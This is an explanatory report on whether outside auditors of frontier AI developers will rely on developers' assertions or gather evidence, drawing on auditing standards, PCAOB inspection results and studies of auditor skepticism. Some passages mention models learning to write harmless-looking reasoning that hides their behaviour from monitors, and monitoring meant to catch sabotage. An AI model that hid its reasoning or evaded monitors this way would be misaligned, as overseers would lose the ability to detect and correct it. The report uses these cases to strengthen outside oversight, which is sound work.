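# Will outside auditors of AI developers accept assertions instead of evidence?

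## What an audit checks, and how evidence differs from an assertion

In an audit, a person or firm independent of a company gathers evidence about the company's claims and reports a conclusion to the people who rely on them. The best-known audits cover financial statements. Auditors also examine privacy practices, greenhouse gas emissions and online platforms, and they are beginning to examine AI safety. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, make public claims about their models' capabilities, training and safeguards, and some now have a duty to let outside auditors check such claims.

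It is uncertain whether auditors will check an AI developer's claims by gathering their own evidence or base their conclusions on the developer's answers to their questions. The two approaches can look alike from outside because both end in a signed report from an independent firm. Financial auditors have long argued over the difference, and their standards supply most of the terms for describing it.

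### Company, auditor and reader

Every audit involves a company that answers for information, an auditor that examines it, and readers who will act on it. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide from the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, calls them the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users. Under the international framework for such work, the intended users must include someone other than the responsible party, so a check that a company commissions only for its own managers does not qualify.

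Readers need an auditor because they cannot check a company's claims themselves. An investor cannot call a company's bank to ask about its balance, and a hospital deciding whether to use a model cannot open the developer's training logs. The company can check, but it benefits if readers believe a favorable answer, and even honest managers can be wrong about what their staff did. The auditor helps the reader only to the extent that it has seen evidence beyond the company's statement.

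Under *AS 1000*, the general auditing standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), management remains responsible for the financial statements, and the auditor is responsible for its opinion on them.

### The terms in the auditing standards

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for audits of public companies in the United States. Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) reissues the ISAs with minor local changes. Both sets of rules cover audits of financial statements. The IAASB has a separate standard for other subjects, ISAE 3000, which is the closest fit for a safety claim. An AI evaluator from outside the accounting profession can claim to comply with ISAE 3000 only if it meets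 rules on ethics and quality control as demanding as those for accountants.

An assertion is a statement the audited company makes for the auditor to check. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, sorts the assertions in financial statements into five kinds. They are that assets exist and recorded transactions happened, that nothing is missing, that the amounts are right, that the company holds the rights and owes the obligations it lists, and that everything is properly classified and described. One line in a balance sheet can contain several assertions, and so can one sentence about an AI model. A developer that writes "we tested the model for dangerous capabilities and found none" is asserting that the tests took place, that it has reported all of them and that it scored them correctly. An auditor would check each of those differently.

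Many engagements legitimately begin with a formal assertion. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) distinguishes attestation engagements, in which someone else does the measuring and the auditor examines the result, from direct engagements, in which the auditor does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, a written assertion is useful because it specifies what the company claims and who is responsible for the claim. The auditor goes wrong by treating the assertion as proof of itself and recording no separate evidence for it.

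The PCAOB defines audit evidence as all the information an auditor uses to reach its conclusions, including information that contradicts management. The XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), the local text of ISA 500, has much the same definition and also counts some absences of information as evidence, such as a manager's refusal to confirm something in writing. Both boards want evidence that is sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency refers to quantity. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of error is higher and less when the evidence is good. Appropriateness refers to quality, meaning relevance to the assertion and reliability. Collecting more evidence does not make up for poor quality. For example, if twenty employees all learned about a training run from the same internal memo, an auditor who interviews them all is still relying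 on a single source.

Information is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is in original documents rather than copies. Company records are more reliable when the company has effective controls over them. The XRB text adds that documents are more reliable than oral evidence, so notes written at a meeting are more reliable than a participant's later account of it. It also warns of important exceptions, for example that an independent source may not know the facts.

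Inquiry means asking people who should know, in writing or in conversation. Auditors do it all the time, but the PCAOB rules that asking company personnel is not enough by itself to support a relevant assertion or a conclusion that a control works. Under the slightly softer international wording, inquiry may turn up a misstatement, but alone it does not ordinarily give enough evidence that there is none. Auditors therefore need corroboration, which is support for an assertion from a source other than the person who made it. Claims about intentions, such as a developer's promise to halt training if a model becomes too dangerous, are hard to corroborate because little outside evidence of an intention may exist. For such claims, the XRB text points auditors to whether managers carried out their stated intentions in the past, what reasons they give, and whether they are able to do what they propose.

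Auditors must obtain written representations, which are signed statements in which managers confirm facts to the auditor. As the XRB's *ISA (NZ) 580* (2011) explains, an auditor could not conclude that management had handed over all the relevant information without asking management whether it had. But a representation is never sufficient evidence on its own for any matter it covers, and even a reliable one does not reduce the other evidence the auditor must obtain. AS 2805, in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards*, sets the same limits. If other evidence contradicts a representation, the auditor should investigate and reconsider whether to rely on the same managers' other representations. Under AS 2805, if an auditor cannot carry out a procedure it considers necessary on a material matter (a scope limitation), management's representation cannot replace the procedure, and the auditor should qualify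 its opinion (give it with a stated exception) or disclaim it (decline to give one).

According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2008), the board reopened ISA 580, the international auditing standard on written representations, in 2004 partly out of concern that auditors were relying too heavily on them. The older text had told auditors to obtain representations on material matters where they could not reasonably expect other sufficient evidence to exist. A few respondents wanted that approach back. The board refused because it might encourage over-reliance, and it thought such cases would be extremely rare. They may be more common in AI, because much of what a developer says about its training cannot currently be confirmed by anyone outside the company.

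Auditors are supposed to bring professional skepticism to their work, which the PCAOB describes as an attitude consisting of a questioning mind and a critical assessment of evidence. They should assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, and should not accept evidence that is less than persuasive. The IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a similar new requirement that auditors must design their procedures without a bias toward either evidence that supports management's assertions or evidence that contradicts them.

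An auditor's confidence in its conclusion depends on how much work it did. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence. Limited assurance involves less work and leaves a larger risk of error, and the conclusion is worded negatively. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* offers model wording in which the auditor reports that nothing came to its attention to indicate a problem with management's assertion. A hurried reader can mistake this for confirmation that there is no problem, but its value depends on where the auditor looked.

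The IAASB is revising the international standards on audit evidence. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would update the definition of audit evidence for digital records and strengthen the requirements for judging relevance and reliability. Comments close on December 15, 2026, and the IAASB aims to issue final standards in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026).

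### One claim at six grades of evidence

Suppose a developer claims that "this model was not trained to make its written reasoning look harmless". Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating or deception. Much of training consists of scoring a model's output and adjusting the model toward higher scores. If the scoring penalizes suspicious-looking reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behavior, which makes the reasoning much less useful as a warning. The evaluator METR asks developers to confirm assumptions of this general type in its assurance checklist. Inquiry is also weakest as proof that something did not happen, which is what this developer claims.

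A bare statement, such as a sentence in the developer's published safety report, could be entirely false. Its writer may never have asked the training team. If it says the model was not "trained to" do something, that phrase may cover only deliberate attempts, so the sentence could be technically true even if someone accidentally applied a penalty that had the same effect.

A signed answer is somewhat better. The auditor can close that loophole by asking whether any score, filter or penalty, at any stage, depended on the content of the reasoning, and can have a named executive sign the reply. One reason ISA 580 gives for getting answers in writing is that the request may prompt managers to consider the matter more rigorously. But the executive probably did not run the training and is passing on what subordinates reported, including any mistakes. The letter may also contain the phrase "to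 the best of my knowledge and belief", which the XRB text lets auditors accept from a signatory with suitable responsibilities and knowledge.

Private interviews let the auditor question the people who would know about such a mistake. Without a manager present, an engineer can contradict the executive or mention a training stage left out of the letter. If the engineer agrees with the executive, the auditor has weak corroboration and is still relying on what company personnel say. The engineer may have worked on only one of five stages, may misremember, or may own shares in the company. If the developer chose the interviewees, the auditor has met only the people the developer wanted it to meet.

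Internal documents such as design notes, scoring specifications and old messages between engineers are harder to shape after the fact than an interview, because staff wrote them before the auditor asked. But they mostly show what the developer intended. Engineers may have written "do not score the reasoning" in a design note, and a software bug could still have scored it. The developer also chooses which documents to hand over. Under AS 1105, an auditor that uses company-produced information as evidence should test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness.

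Training records that the auditor selects are much stronger evidence, because the developer no longer chooses which records the auditor sees. The auditor asks for a list of every training run, picks some, and reads their scoring code, settings and logs, which show what ran rather than what was planned. If it picks the runs that look riskiest, PCAOB rules don't allow it to project the results to the rest. It could instead draw a sample or examine every run. The PCAOB considers examining everything suitable where an auditor can automate the procedure effectively, which might well be true of a search through the scoring code.

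The auditor still has to check that the list of training runs is complete. ISA 500 gives a similar example about unpaid bills. An auditor who suspects that a company has understated its debts learns nothing relevant from the debts already in the books, and should look at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements. Likewise, the auditor of an AI developer cannot pick a training run that is missing from the list. The auditor would have to start elsewhere, perhaps with records of computing use, and see whether the listed runs account for the total. If the developer rents its computers, the auditor can ask the provider directly for confirmation. If the developer forwards the provider's electronic records, AS 1105 calls for the auditor to test whether the developer modified them, or to test the developer's controls over them.

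The highest of the six grades is reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure that company staff carried out first. The auditor might rerun the developer's search for any scoring code that reads the reasoning, or restart a stretch of training from a saved copy of the model and compare the scores with those in the log. The claim could still be false. A repeated search misses whatever the original was not designed to find, and the saved copy may not belong to the model that customers use. Training can also put pressure on the reasoning indirectly, for instance through examples that an older model produced after its developer had penalized its reasoning. The new model's reasoning would then look harmless even though every record of its training was accurate.

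The order is not rigid. An auditor may learn more from a candid engineer than from a thousand log files, and a good audit would combine several grades of evidence. Roughly, the higher the grade, the more separate things would have to go wrong or be faked for an auditor to accept a false claim.

An auditor's access limits how much assurance an audit can provide. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, explicitly links the two in four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, an audit typically takes a few weeks, and the auditor queries several versions of a model through a software interface and sees a limited amount of non-public information. A more extensive level takes at least months and includes staff interviews, some continuous monitoring and access to unredacted safety cases (a developer's structured arguments that its system is safe). The highest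 involves continuous verification designed to detect active deception. An auditor at the lowest level could fairly easily obtain a signed answer about the reasoning claim, but would probably not get to choose which training records to inspect.

### Audits, capability tests and reviews of reports

People also use the word "audit" loosely for other outside work on AI, such as capability tests, which measure what a model can do, like breaking into a computer network. The tester does the measuring, so the work resembles a direct engagement and yields first-hand evidence. But the evidence covers one version of a model under one set of conditions, and reveals little about how the developer trained it. The tester can also rely on assertions, above all that the tested version is the one the developer will release.

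A reviewer of a developer's report examines its argument, checking whether the conclusion follows if the stated facts are true. The reviewer can find real gaps without testing any of those facts. An AI safety auditor tests the facts. Suppose a developer argues that its model is low-risk because the model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks and because a monitoring system would catch an attempt. A capability tester can measure the first point, and a reviewer can judge whether the two points together justify "low-risk". An auditor would want records showing whether the monitoring system was running, how much of the model's activity it covered, and what happened to the alerts. An audit can include a capability test and a review, but neither is a substitute for those records.

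### When an auditor accepts an assertion

For forecasting purposes, an auditor accepts an assertion when a conclusion in its report depends on a claim by the company that the auditor did not corroborate, and the auditor does not tell the reader so.

A conclusion depends on a claim when it would have to change if the claim were false. Conclusions usually don't depend on background about the company's history, but they do depend on the reasoning claim above in any report that treats the chain of thought as a safeguard.

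Corroboration must come from a source other than the person who made the claim, so a signed letter from the executive who made it doesn't corroborate it. An auditor could meet this requirement just by interviewing one engineer and still fall short of the PCAOB's rule on inquiry.

The auditor must make clear to the reader which conclusion depends on which claim. A general notice that the auditor relied on information from the company is not enough, but a statement like this is: "The developer told us that no stage of training scored the reasoning; we did not check this, and our view of the monitoring depends on it." Here too the definition is more lenient than financial auditing, where an auditor that lacks sufficient evidence on a material matter cannot fix the problem by disclosing it beneath a clean opinion.

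Under this definition, an auditor accepts an assertion when it passes on a claim without checking it, even if the claim is true. An auditor that tests a claim properly but misses a clever forgery has not accepted an assertion. Answering the question therefore requires knowing what the auditor did, but not whether the developer was honest. The full account is in the auditor's working papers, which record what it examined and why it reached its conclusion. Outsiders usually see only the published report, and if that doesn't describe the auditor's checks, they can't tell which claims it tested and which it copied.

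## What inspectors find wrong in audits of public companies

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, inspects audits of companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors read auditors' working papers, which outsiders cannot see, and publish much of what they find. Their reports are probably the best record of how often trained auditors, working under strict rules on evidence, sign an opinion without enough evidence to support it.

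### How an inspection works

The PCAOB annually inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients and inspects smaller firms at least every three years. In 2025 its staff examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). Inspectors arrive after the auditor has signed, usually within seven months, and the firm has no say in what they examine. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), they choose a few areas of each audit, such as revenue or inventory, then read the working papers for those areas and interview the audit team.

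If inspectors still see a problem after talking to the audit team, they send the firm a comment form, and the firm can answer in writing. The firm later sees a draft of the inspection report and has 30 days to challenge it. The PCAOB is shortening the time auditors have to assemble their final files, from 45 days after the audit report to 14, partly to reduce the opportunity for improper changes.

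Part I.A of an inspection report lists the audits where inspectors believe the firm signed its opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence. The opinion may concern the financial statements, the company's internal controls over financial reporting, or both. Part I.B covers breaches of other rules, such as failing to ask the audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) about fraud, and Part I.C covers independence. The PCAOB publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality control system only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months.

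A Part I.A deficiency is a fault in the auditor's work, and the company's accounts may still be correct. Inspectors usually can't tell whether they are, because they have only the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, and no direct access to its managers or books. The auditor's work is also what matters in deciding whether an auditor accepted an assertion, but Part I.A also includes auditors who tested a claim badly, for example with too small a sample.

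### The deficiency rates

The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits that end up in Part I.A. Across all firms, it was 46% in 2023, 38% in 2024 (revised from the PCAOB's first estimate of 39%) and 23% in 2025. The 2023 figures below come from the PCAOB staff update and the later ones from Jha.

| Firms inspected | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
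| Six largest US firms (the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton) | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Smaller US firms outside the global networks | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |

The Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. Their deficiency rate was only 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, before it jumped to 26% in 2022. The 2025 rate was the lowest of the six years from 2020 to 2025, but the recent improvement started from an unusually high rate. The next two firms by size did much worse in 2025, with rates of 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, as Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement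 in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reported. BDO's rate was still down from 86% two years earlier.

Elsewhere the trend has gone the other way. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) surveys its members each year about their inspections of the largest audit networks. In its 2025 survey, 35% of inspected audits of listed companies had at least one finding, up from 34% in 2024 and 26% in 2022 but below the 47% of 2014, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. IFIAR called the trend troubling and asked the networks to find out why it continues. National regulators don't all count the same things, so the difference between this 35% and the American 23% is weak evidence that American auditors are better. The UK's Financial Reporting Council, for instance, has traditionally graded each audit on a scale from good to needing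 significant improvement.

### An untested discount report

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes an audit of a company in the materials sector, which it calls Issuer B. The company subtracted customer discounts from the revenue it recorded, so recording too little in discounts would make its revenue look too high. Deloitte had identified revenue as a fraud risk.

Deloitte tested one of the discount programs using a report that the company had produced. It did not test the report's accuracy or the company's controls over that accuracy.

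Suppose the company sold $100 million of goods under the program and its report showed $6 million in discounts. The auditor subtracts the discounts from the sales, gets $94 million, and sees that the ledger also has $94 million. This confirms only that the company subtracted correctly. If customers had actually earned $9 million in discounts, the two $94 million figures would still match, because the report and the ledger would contain the same error.

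Deloitte could have picked some customers, read their contracts, calculated the discount each had earned, and compared the results with the report and with the credits those customers received. Or it could have tested the controls over the report, for instance by finding out who could change a discount rate in the system and whether anyone checked the changes.

The inspectors said that Deloitte had not done the work needed to tell whether the discounts were right, but they did not say that the discounts were wrong. They also found a second deficiency in the same audit, which was that Deloitte had no reasonable basis for the assumptions in its own estimate of how many customers would fail to pay. That is also a lack of evidence, but Deloitte was not accepting an assertion, because the unsupported numbers were its own.

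An auditor of an AI developer could easily repeat the mistake made with the discount report. Suppose a developer says its staff review 98% of the alerts from its monitoring system within a day. It gives the auditor a spreadsheet of 2,000 alerts and their review times, and the auditor also calculates 98%. If the export left out alerts that nobody ever opened, that figure is too high, even if the auditor's arithmetic is correct. To find the missing alerts, the auditor would need to pick alerts from the raw logs and check whether they appear in the spreadsheet.

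### The recurring deficiencies

Inspectors often find that auditors have not adequately tested information from the company. This includes invoices and shipping documents the company issued and reports from its computer systems, according to PCAOB guidance (2024). Bank records and customers' purchase orders count as external. Atwood (2024) reports in *PCAOB staff offers observations, recommendations for auditors' evaluation of audit evidence* that 17% of the comment forms in each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles involved auditors who had not done enough to test the accuracy and completeness of company-produced information or other data and reports.

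The PCAOB staff's examples from 2024 include auditors who used a company's list of year-end inventory without testing whether it was accurate and complete. Others tested a subsidiary's inventory only by reviewing the company's own reconciliation. Some auditors looking for fraudulent bookkeeping entries chose which entries to examine without sufficiently checking that they had the full set. An auditor who relies on an AI developer's list of training runs likewise needs to check that the list is complete.

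Auditors also fail to challenge the assumptions behind managers' estimates. Many numbers in financial statements are partly forecasts. For example, when a company has bought another business, the value it records for that business may depend on how fast it expects the business to grow. If managers assume 8% growth and 4% is more realistic, the company may need to record a large loss. An auditor should compare the assumption with evidence such as past growth, current orders and how accurate the managers' earlier forecasts were. In some of the audits that PCAOB staff criticized, the auditors had done nothing to evaluate the significant assumptions beyond reading the company's memos about them.

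This may be the deficiency that AI auditors are most likely to repeat, because safety arguments depend on estimates that are much less settled than a growth forecast. A developer might argue that its model poses little risk because monitoring would catch 95% of sabotage attempts, and it would probably have a thoughtful internal memo explaining that number. An auditor who only reads the memo and finds it reasonable has reviewed the developer's argument but hasn't tested the number. To test it, the auditor would want to see the attempts the developer used to measure it, ask whether a capable model would behave like that, and try some harder ones. Several of the audits the PCAOB staff criticized also relied on a company's specialist without testing the data the company had given the specialist. An AI auditor could do the same with an outside expert's report if the expert worked from data the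 developer chose.

The third recurring problem involves management review controls, in which a manager looks over a figure, such as the value of an investment, and is supposed to catch mistakes. They are hard to audit because a careful review and a careless one can leave the same signature. The PCAOB staff described audit teams that did not evaluate what the reviewer had done to decide whether the assumptions were reasonable. Such an auditor knows at most that a review took place, not how large an error would have prompted a question or whether the reviewer had accurate figures.

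AI developers rely heavily on this sort of control, such as when a safety committee approves a release or a senior researcher signs off on test results. Minutes that record only "reviewed and approved" don't show whether the committee could have caught a serious problem. The auditor should find out which results the members saw and how long they had to read them, and could also look for a case in which the committee asked for more work or delayed a release. If there has never been one, the committee may be approving whatever it receives.

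Some auditors also tested a company's controls partway through the year and never checked, or even asked, whether the controls were still working at year-end. AI developers change models and safeguards far more often than most companies change their accounting systems, so an auditor who tests a monitoring system in March has little evidence about the model that the developer releases in June.

Auditors of many public companies must describe in their reports the matters that required especially difficult judgment, called critical audit matters, and explain how they dealt with them. PCAOB staff found that some reports described procedures the auditors had not performed, or had not performed as described, and readers had no way of knowing this. So an AI auditor's published account of its checks is much better than no account, but it is still an assertion until someone compares it with the working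 papers.

These problems persist. Most of the staff's examples for 2024 also appeared in its update for 2023. In 2024, the PCAOB decided whether firms had fixed the quality control problems identified in 101 inspection reports. About a third of those reports had at least one problem that the firm had not fixed to the board's satisfaction.

### What the rates can support

Inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky, so neither the 23% nor the 46% should be taken as the chance that an ordinary audit lacks enough evidence. At the firms they inspect every year, 74% to 78% of selections from 2022 to 2024 were based on risk, and most of the rest were random. In 2024 the PCAOB staff expected 37% of risk-based selections to end up in Part I.A, against 19% of random ones, which suggests the headline rate was much too high for a typical audit. But in 2023 the two figures were 40% and 39%, so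 choosing by risk had made almost no difference.

The random samples are small, which may explain some of this. Inspectors picked 12 Deloitte audits at random in both 2024 and 2025, and none of the 24 appeared in Part I.A. That is encouraging, but if 10% of Deloitte's audits were deficient, a random sample of 24 would still contain no deficient ones about 8% of the time.

Inspection results also understate how many audits have deficiencies, because inspectors look at only part of each audit and can miss problems in the rest. They sometimes check routine areas that they have rarely examined before, such as debt and ordinary expenses. In 2024, 10% of those checks found a deficiency, down from 15% in 2023. An audit covers many such areas, so the chance that at least one has a deficiency could be well above 10%.

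There is little evidence on whether deficiencies predict wrong accounts. After a Part I.A finding, firms often do the missing work. Sometimes it confirms the original opinion, and sometimes it reveals an error that leads the company to restate (correct and reissue) its accounts. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's advocacy group, counts one restatement among 312 audits reviewed in 2025. The PCAOB reviewed 780 audits that year, so the count leaves out more than half of them. For those 312, it suggests that most audits with missing evidence were of accounts that were roughly right, or at least that nobody found otherwise. Deloitte's 2025 inspection led to no restatements.

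The low number of restatements is little reassurance about AI audits. Most companies keep reasonably accurate books, and accountants, banks and tax authorities check parts of them, so an auditor who skips a test will usually miss no serious error. Frontier developers are making newer kinds of claims about systems they do not fully understand, so an untested claim about a model's training may be wrong more often than an untested discount report.

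### The fall in 2025

It is also unclear whether the latest figures reflect better audits or more lenient inspections. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that improvement explains all of the drop in the Big Four's rate from 20% to 8%. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, he estimates the odds that chance alone explains the drop at about 1 in 14,000. He calculates that the rate would have been 14% to 17% if the earlier trend had continued. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5%.

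Kramer notes that the PCAOB dated its reports on the Big Four between May 21 and July 22, 2026, while the previous year's reports all had the same date. He suspects that firms challenged their draft findings and that the board removed some. He admits that this is speculation about a confidential process, and he does not accuse anyone of a particular intervention. He suggests that audit committees ask their auditors what changed between the draft and the final report.

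His suspicion is reasonable given the politics. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the PCAOB, and has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The previous chair, Erica Williams, was forced out in July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary cases against auditors in 2025, down from 51, and that its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* reports that more than 98% of the fines in auditing cases came before Williams left.

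However, the improvement was visible before the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026. In September 2025, the acting chair described better preliminary results for the largest firms, according to Thomson Reuters. The rate also fell from 52% to 18% at the other US firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, which have much less political influence than the Big Four. That drop could reflect better auditing or gentler inspections at all firms, but it doesn't fit well with favoritism toward the biggest ones. Some of the improvement is probably real, but Logothetis has said that the PCAOB is still working out what caused it, so for now the 8% deserves less weight than the earlier figures.

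Future rates may be even harder to compare. Logothetis wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to help identify risky clients and areas, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). The firms know their clients best, and Logothetis says the change could let the PCAOB inspect more audits. But inspectors would then rely partly on the firms to tell them where the problems are. The PCAOB has postponed its new quality control standard to December 15, 2026, according to its *All Inspections Updates* page. It has since proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

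### A rough base rate

Deloitte's figures give a rough estimate of how often auditors accept company information without testing it enough. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors reviewed parts of 183 Deloitte audits and put about 24 of them in Part I.A. According to the PCAOB, the firm had not sufficiently tested data or reports that it used in its own tests in six audits (about 3% of those reviewed), and had not sufficiently tested an estimate in five. Together these make up at most about 6% of the audits reviewed, since some audits may be in both groups. This could overstate how often auditors accept assertions, because the firm did some testing in some of these audits, or understate it, because inspectors saw only parts of each audit.

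A rate of 3% to 6% is therefore a reasonable guess for one of the best audit firms in the world, in the areas that inspectors chose to examine. Rates at smaller firms are probably several times higher, judging by their overall deficiency rates. New AI auditors may be more like the smaller firms, since few will have Deloitte's training programs or experience of annual inspections, and they do not yet face an inspector like the PCAOB. Their rate could easily be higher still, unless they tell readers plainly which claims they did not check.

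## What experiments show about auditors' skepticism

Inspectors can tell from working papers that an auditor didn't test a company report, but they often can't tell why. The auditor may have run out of time, felt intimidated by the finance director, or noticed the gap and decided that raising it would do no good. Experimenters can separate these explanations by giving auditors the same case, with one detail randomly varied between them. Most of these cases are short and involve no real client, so the direction of an effect is more reliable than its size.

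### Neutrality and presumptive doubt

Researchers disagree about what a skeptical auditor should assume at the start. A neutral auditor neither believes nor disbelieves managers, as the PCAOB's standards require. An auditor who starts from presumptive doubt assumes some dishonesty until the evidence indicates otherwise. If a developer gave a confident and plausible answer about a model's training, a neutral auditor might be satisfied with one supporting document. A doubting auditor would ask whether the developer could have produced the same document if the answer were false.

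The most common measure of skepticism is a questionnaire that the accounting researcher Kathy Hurtt published in 2010. Its 30 questions cover six traits that Hurtt regards as stable parts of a person's character, including the search for knowledge and suspension of judgment (a tendency to wait for more information before deciding). Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the professional skepticism construct in mindset and attitude theory*, quote two of the statements, "I think that learning is exciting" and "I take my time when making decisions", but someone could agree with both and still believe everything a finance director said.

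In *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014) compared two views of skepticism, neutrality and presumptive doubt, in an experiment with 96 auditors, from seniors to partners, at a Big Four firm in the Netherlands. They measured neutrality with Hurtt's scale and presumptive doubt with an older scale of trust in other people, scored in reverse. Distrust predicted the auditors' judgments and decisions better than Hurtt's scale, especially when the company's control environment was riskier. This doesn't prove that distrustful auditors are more accurate, since a person who doubts everyone will look skeptical even when the managers are right.

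Other tests of Hurtt's scale have also been disappointing. Some international firms told trainees their scores and urged the low scorers to be more skeptical. In *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*, Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey had participants answer the questionnaire and, a week later, examine two cases in which a customer's reply disagreed with the company's records. The scores did not predict how skeptically people behaved. *Exploratory Factor Analysis on Hurtt's Professional Skepticism Scale*, a study in Malaysia, found that only five of the six traits were relevant. Respondents thought the sixth, suspension of judgment, could delay their work.

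Nolder and Kadous argue that general traits poorly predict what someone will do on a particular audit, and that skepticism depends heavily on the situation. If they are right, an organization can't make its audits skeptical just by hiring skeptical people.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

An auditor can notice that something looks wrong and do nothing about it. Researchers call noticing a problem skeptical judgment, and following up on it, such as by asking for another document, skeptical action. Blum and Hatfield (2025), in *Duality in skepticism*, argue that different conditions favor each, because noticing requires attention to risk, while acting often means taking a personal risk, such as annoying a supervisor. According to Mays Business School's *Spotting Problems vs. Taking Action* (2025), one of their two studies examined auditors' natural attention to risk and tolerance of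 it, and the other induced contrasting mindsets. In both, the mindsets that best helped auditors notice problems differed from those that best helped them act. Training auditors to be vigilant could therefore partly backfire, because a vigilant auditor also thinks about the personal risk of speaking up.

Difficult clients seem to widen the gap between the risk auditors see and the scrutiny they apply. The University of Florida's *Uncooperative clients can undermine audit quality, according to new study* (2025) describes four studies by Michael Ricci and Dan Rimkus on clients who answer slowly, send disorganized evidence, make themselves hard to reach or behave aggressively. Auditors, especially younger ones, judged such clients to be riskier but scrutinized them less. Experienced client managers seemed to know this. In one experiment, managers who were deliberately misreporting were more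 likely to be uncooperative, correctly expecting this to deter the auditor.

Client rudeness has a similar effect, according to *Rudeness is hurting auditors' ability to protect the public* (Mokhtar, 2025). Mokhtar and two colleagues asked 114 experienced auditors how likely they were to challenge a client's preferred inventory write-down, which rested on weak assumptions. Those who had read about a rude client were less likely to challenge it. In a separate survey of 70 auditors in Canada and the United States, 90% had experienced negative behavior from clients.

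AI auditors will meet uncooperative developers, though not necessarily dishonest ones. Engineers rushing to release a model may take a week to answer a question and then send a messy folder. An evaluator who then asks for less evidence would repeat the young auditors' mistake.

The evaluator might also have a sensible reason to hold back, because clients can respond to skepticism by giving the auditor less evidence. Eutsler, Holderness and colleagues (2019), in *Auditor Skepticism and Client Ill Will*, ran an experiment with 137 people who had worked with external auditors from the company's side. Those who faced a highly skeptical auditor felt more ill will, handed over less evidence and recommended more strongly that the company switch auditors. Flattering the client beforehand reduced the problem. In a second experiment, with 183 people, high skepticism caused less resentment among those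 who knew their evidence did not support their position. The American Accounting Association's *How Auditors' Client Service Affects Managers' Cooperation with Auditor Evidence Requests* reports a more encouraging result from two experiments with over 100 finance professionals. Managers answered faster and more fully when auditors were respectful, communicated well and caused little disruption, even when the information hurt the managers' own interests.

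This effect is probably stronger in AI. A listed company must be audited, so a finance director who gets rid of one skeptical auditor must still satisfy the next. Many developers have let outside evaluators in voluntarily, and an annoyed developer could stop doing so. Evaluators therefore have a motive to stay agreeable even if the developer doesn't pay them. Politeness itself does little harm, but evaluators on friendly terms with a developer will find it hard to tell whether they have also started asking easier questions.

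### Junior auditors and senior managers

In many audits, people in their early twenties question finance managers with decades of experience. In a 2013 experiment, Bradley Bennett and Richard Hatfield tested how this mismatch affects evidence collection. The International Federation of Accountants summarizes the experiment in *The Impact of the Social Mismatch between Young Staff Auditors*. The participants were American graduate students who had worked full-time in public accounting for at least one busy season. They had to resolve discrepancies between a company's records and what its customers had confirmed. An accounting professional played the company's controller (its head of accounting), who had information they might need, and the participants decided whether to go and ask.

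83% of the students went to ask questions in person when the controller was about their own age and experience, but only 35% did when the controller was older and more experienced. Some of the older controllers also tried to undermine the students' confidence, for instance by remarking that the matter was "very simple", but this made no difference. That seems odd given Mokhtar's result, but perhaps seniority alone had already deterred most of the students, while only open rudeness affected Mokhtar's experienced auditors.

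The participants who avoided the controller collected less evidence and reached worse conclusions. They also often wrote vague working papers, so a reviewer would have trouble seeing what was missing.

When participants could email the older controller instead, 69% asked for more evidence. This is good news for AI evaluators, who can put many of their questions in writing. But written questions give the developer time to polish its answers and let it have one person write all of them. An evaluator could send written questions first and follow up with interviews. A senior colleague could also come along, as IFAC suggests for young auditors.

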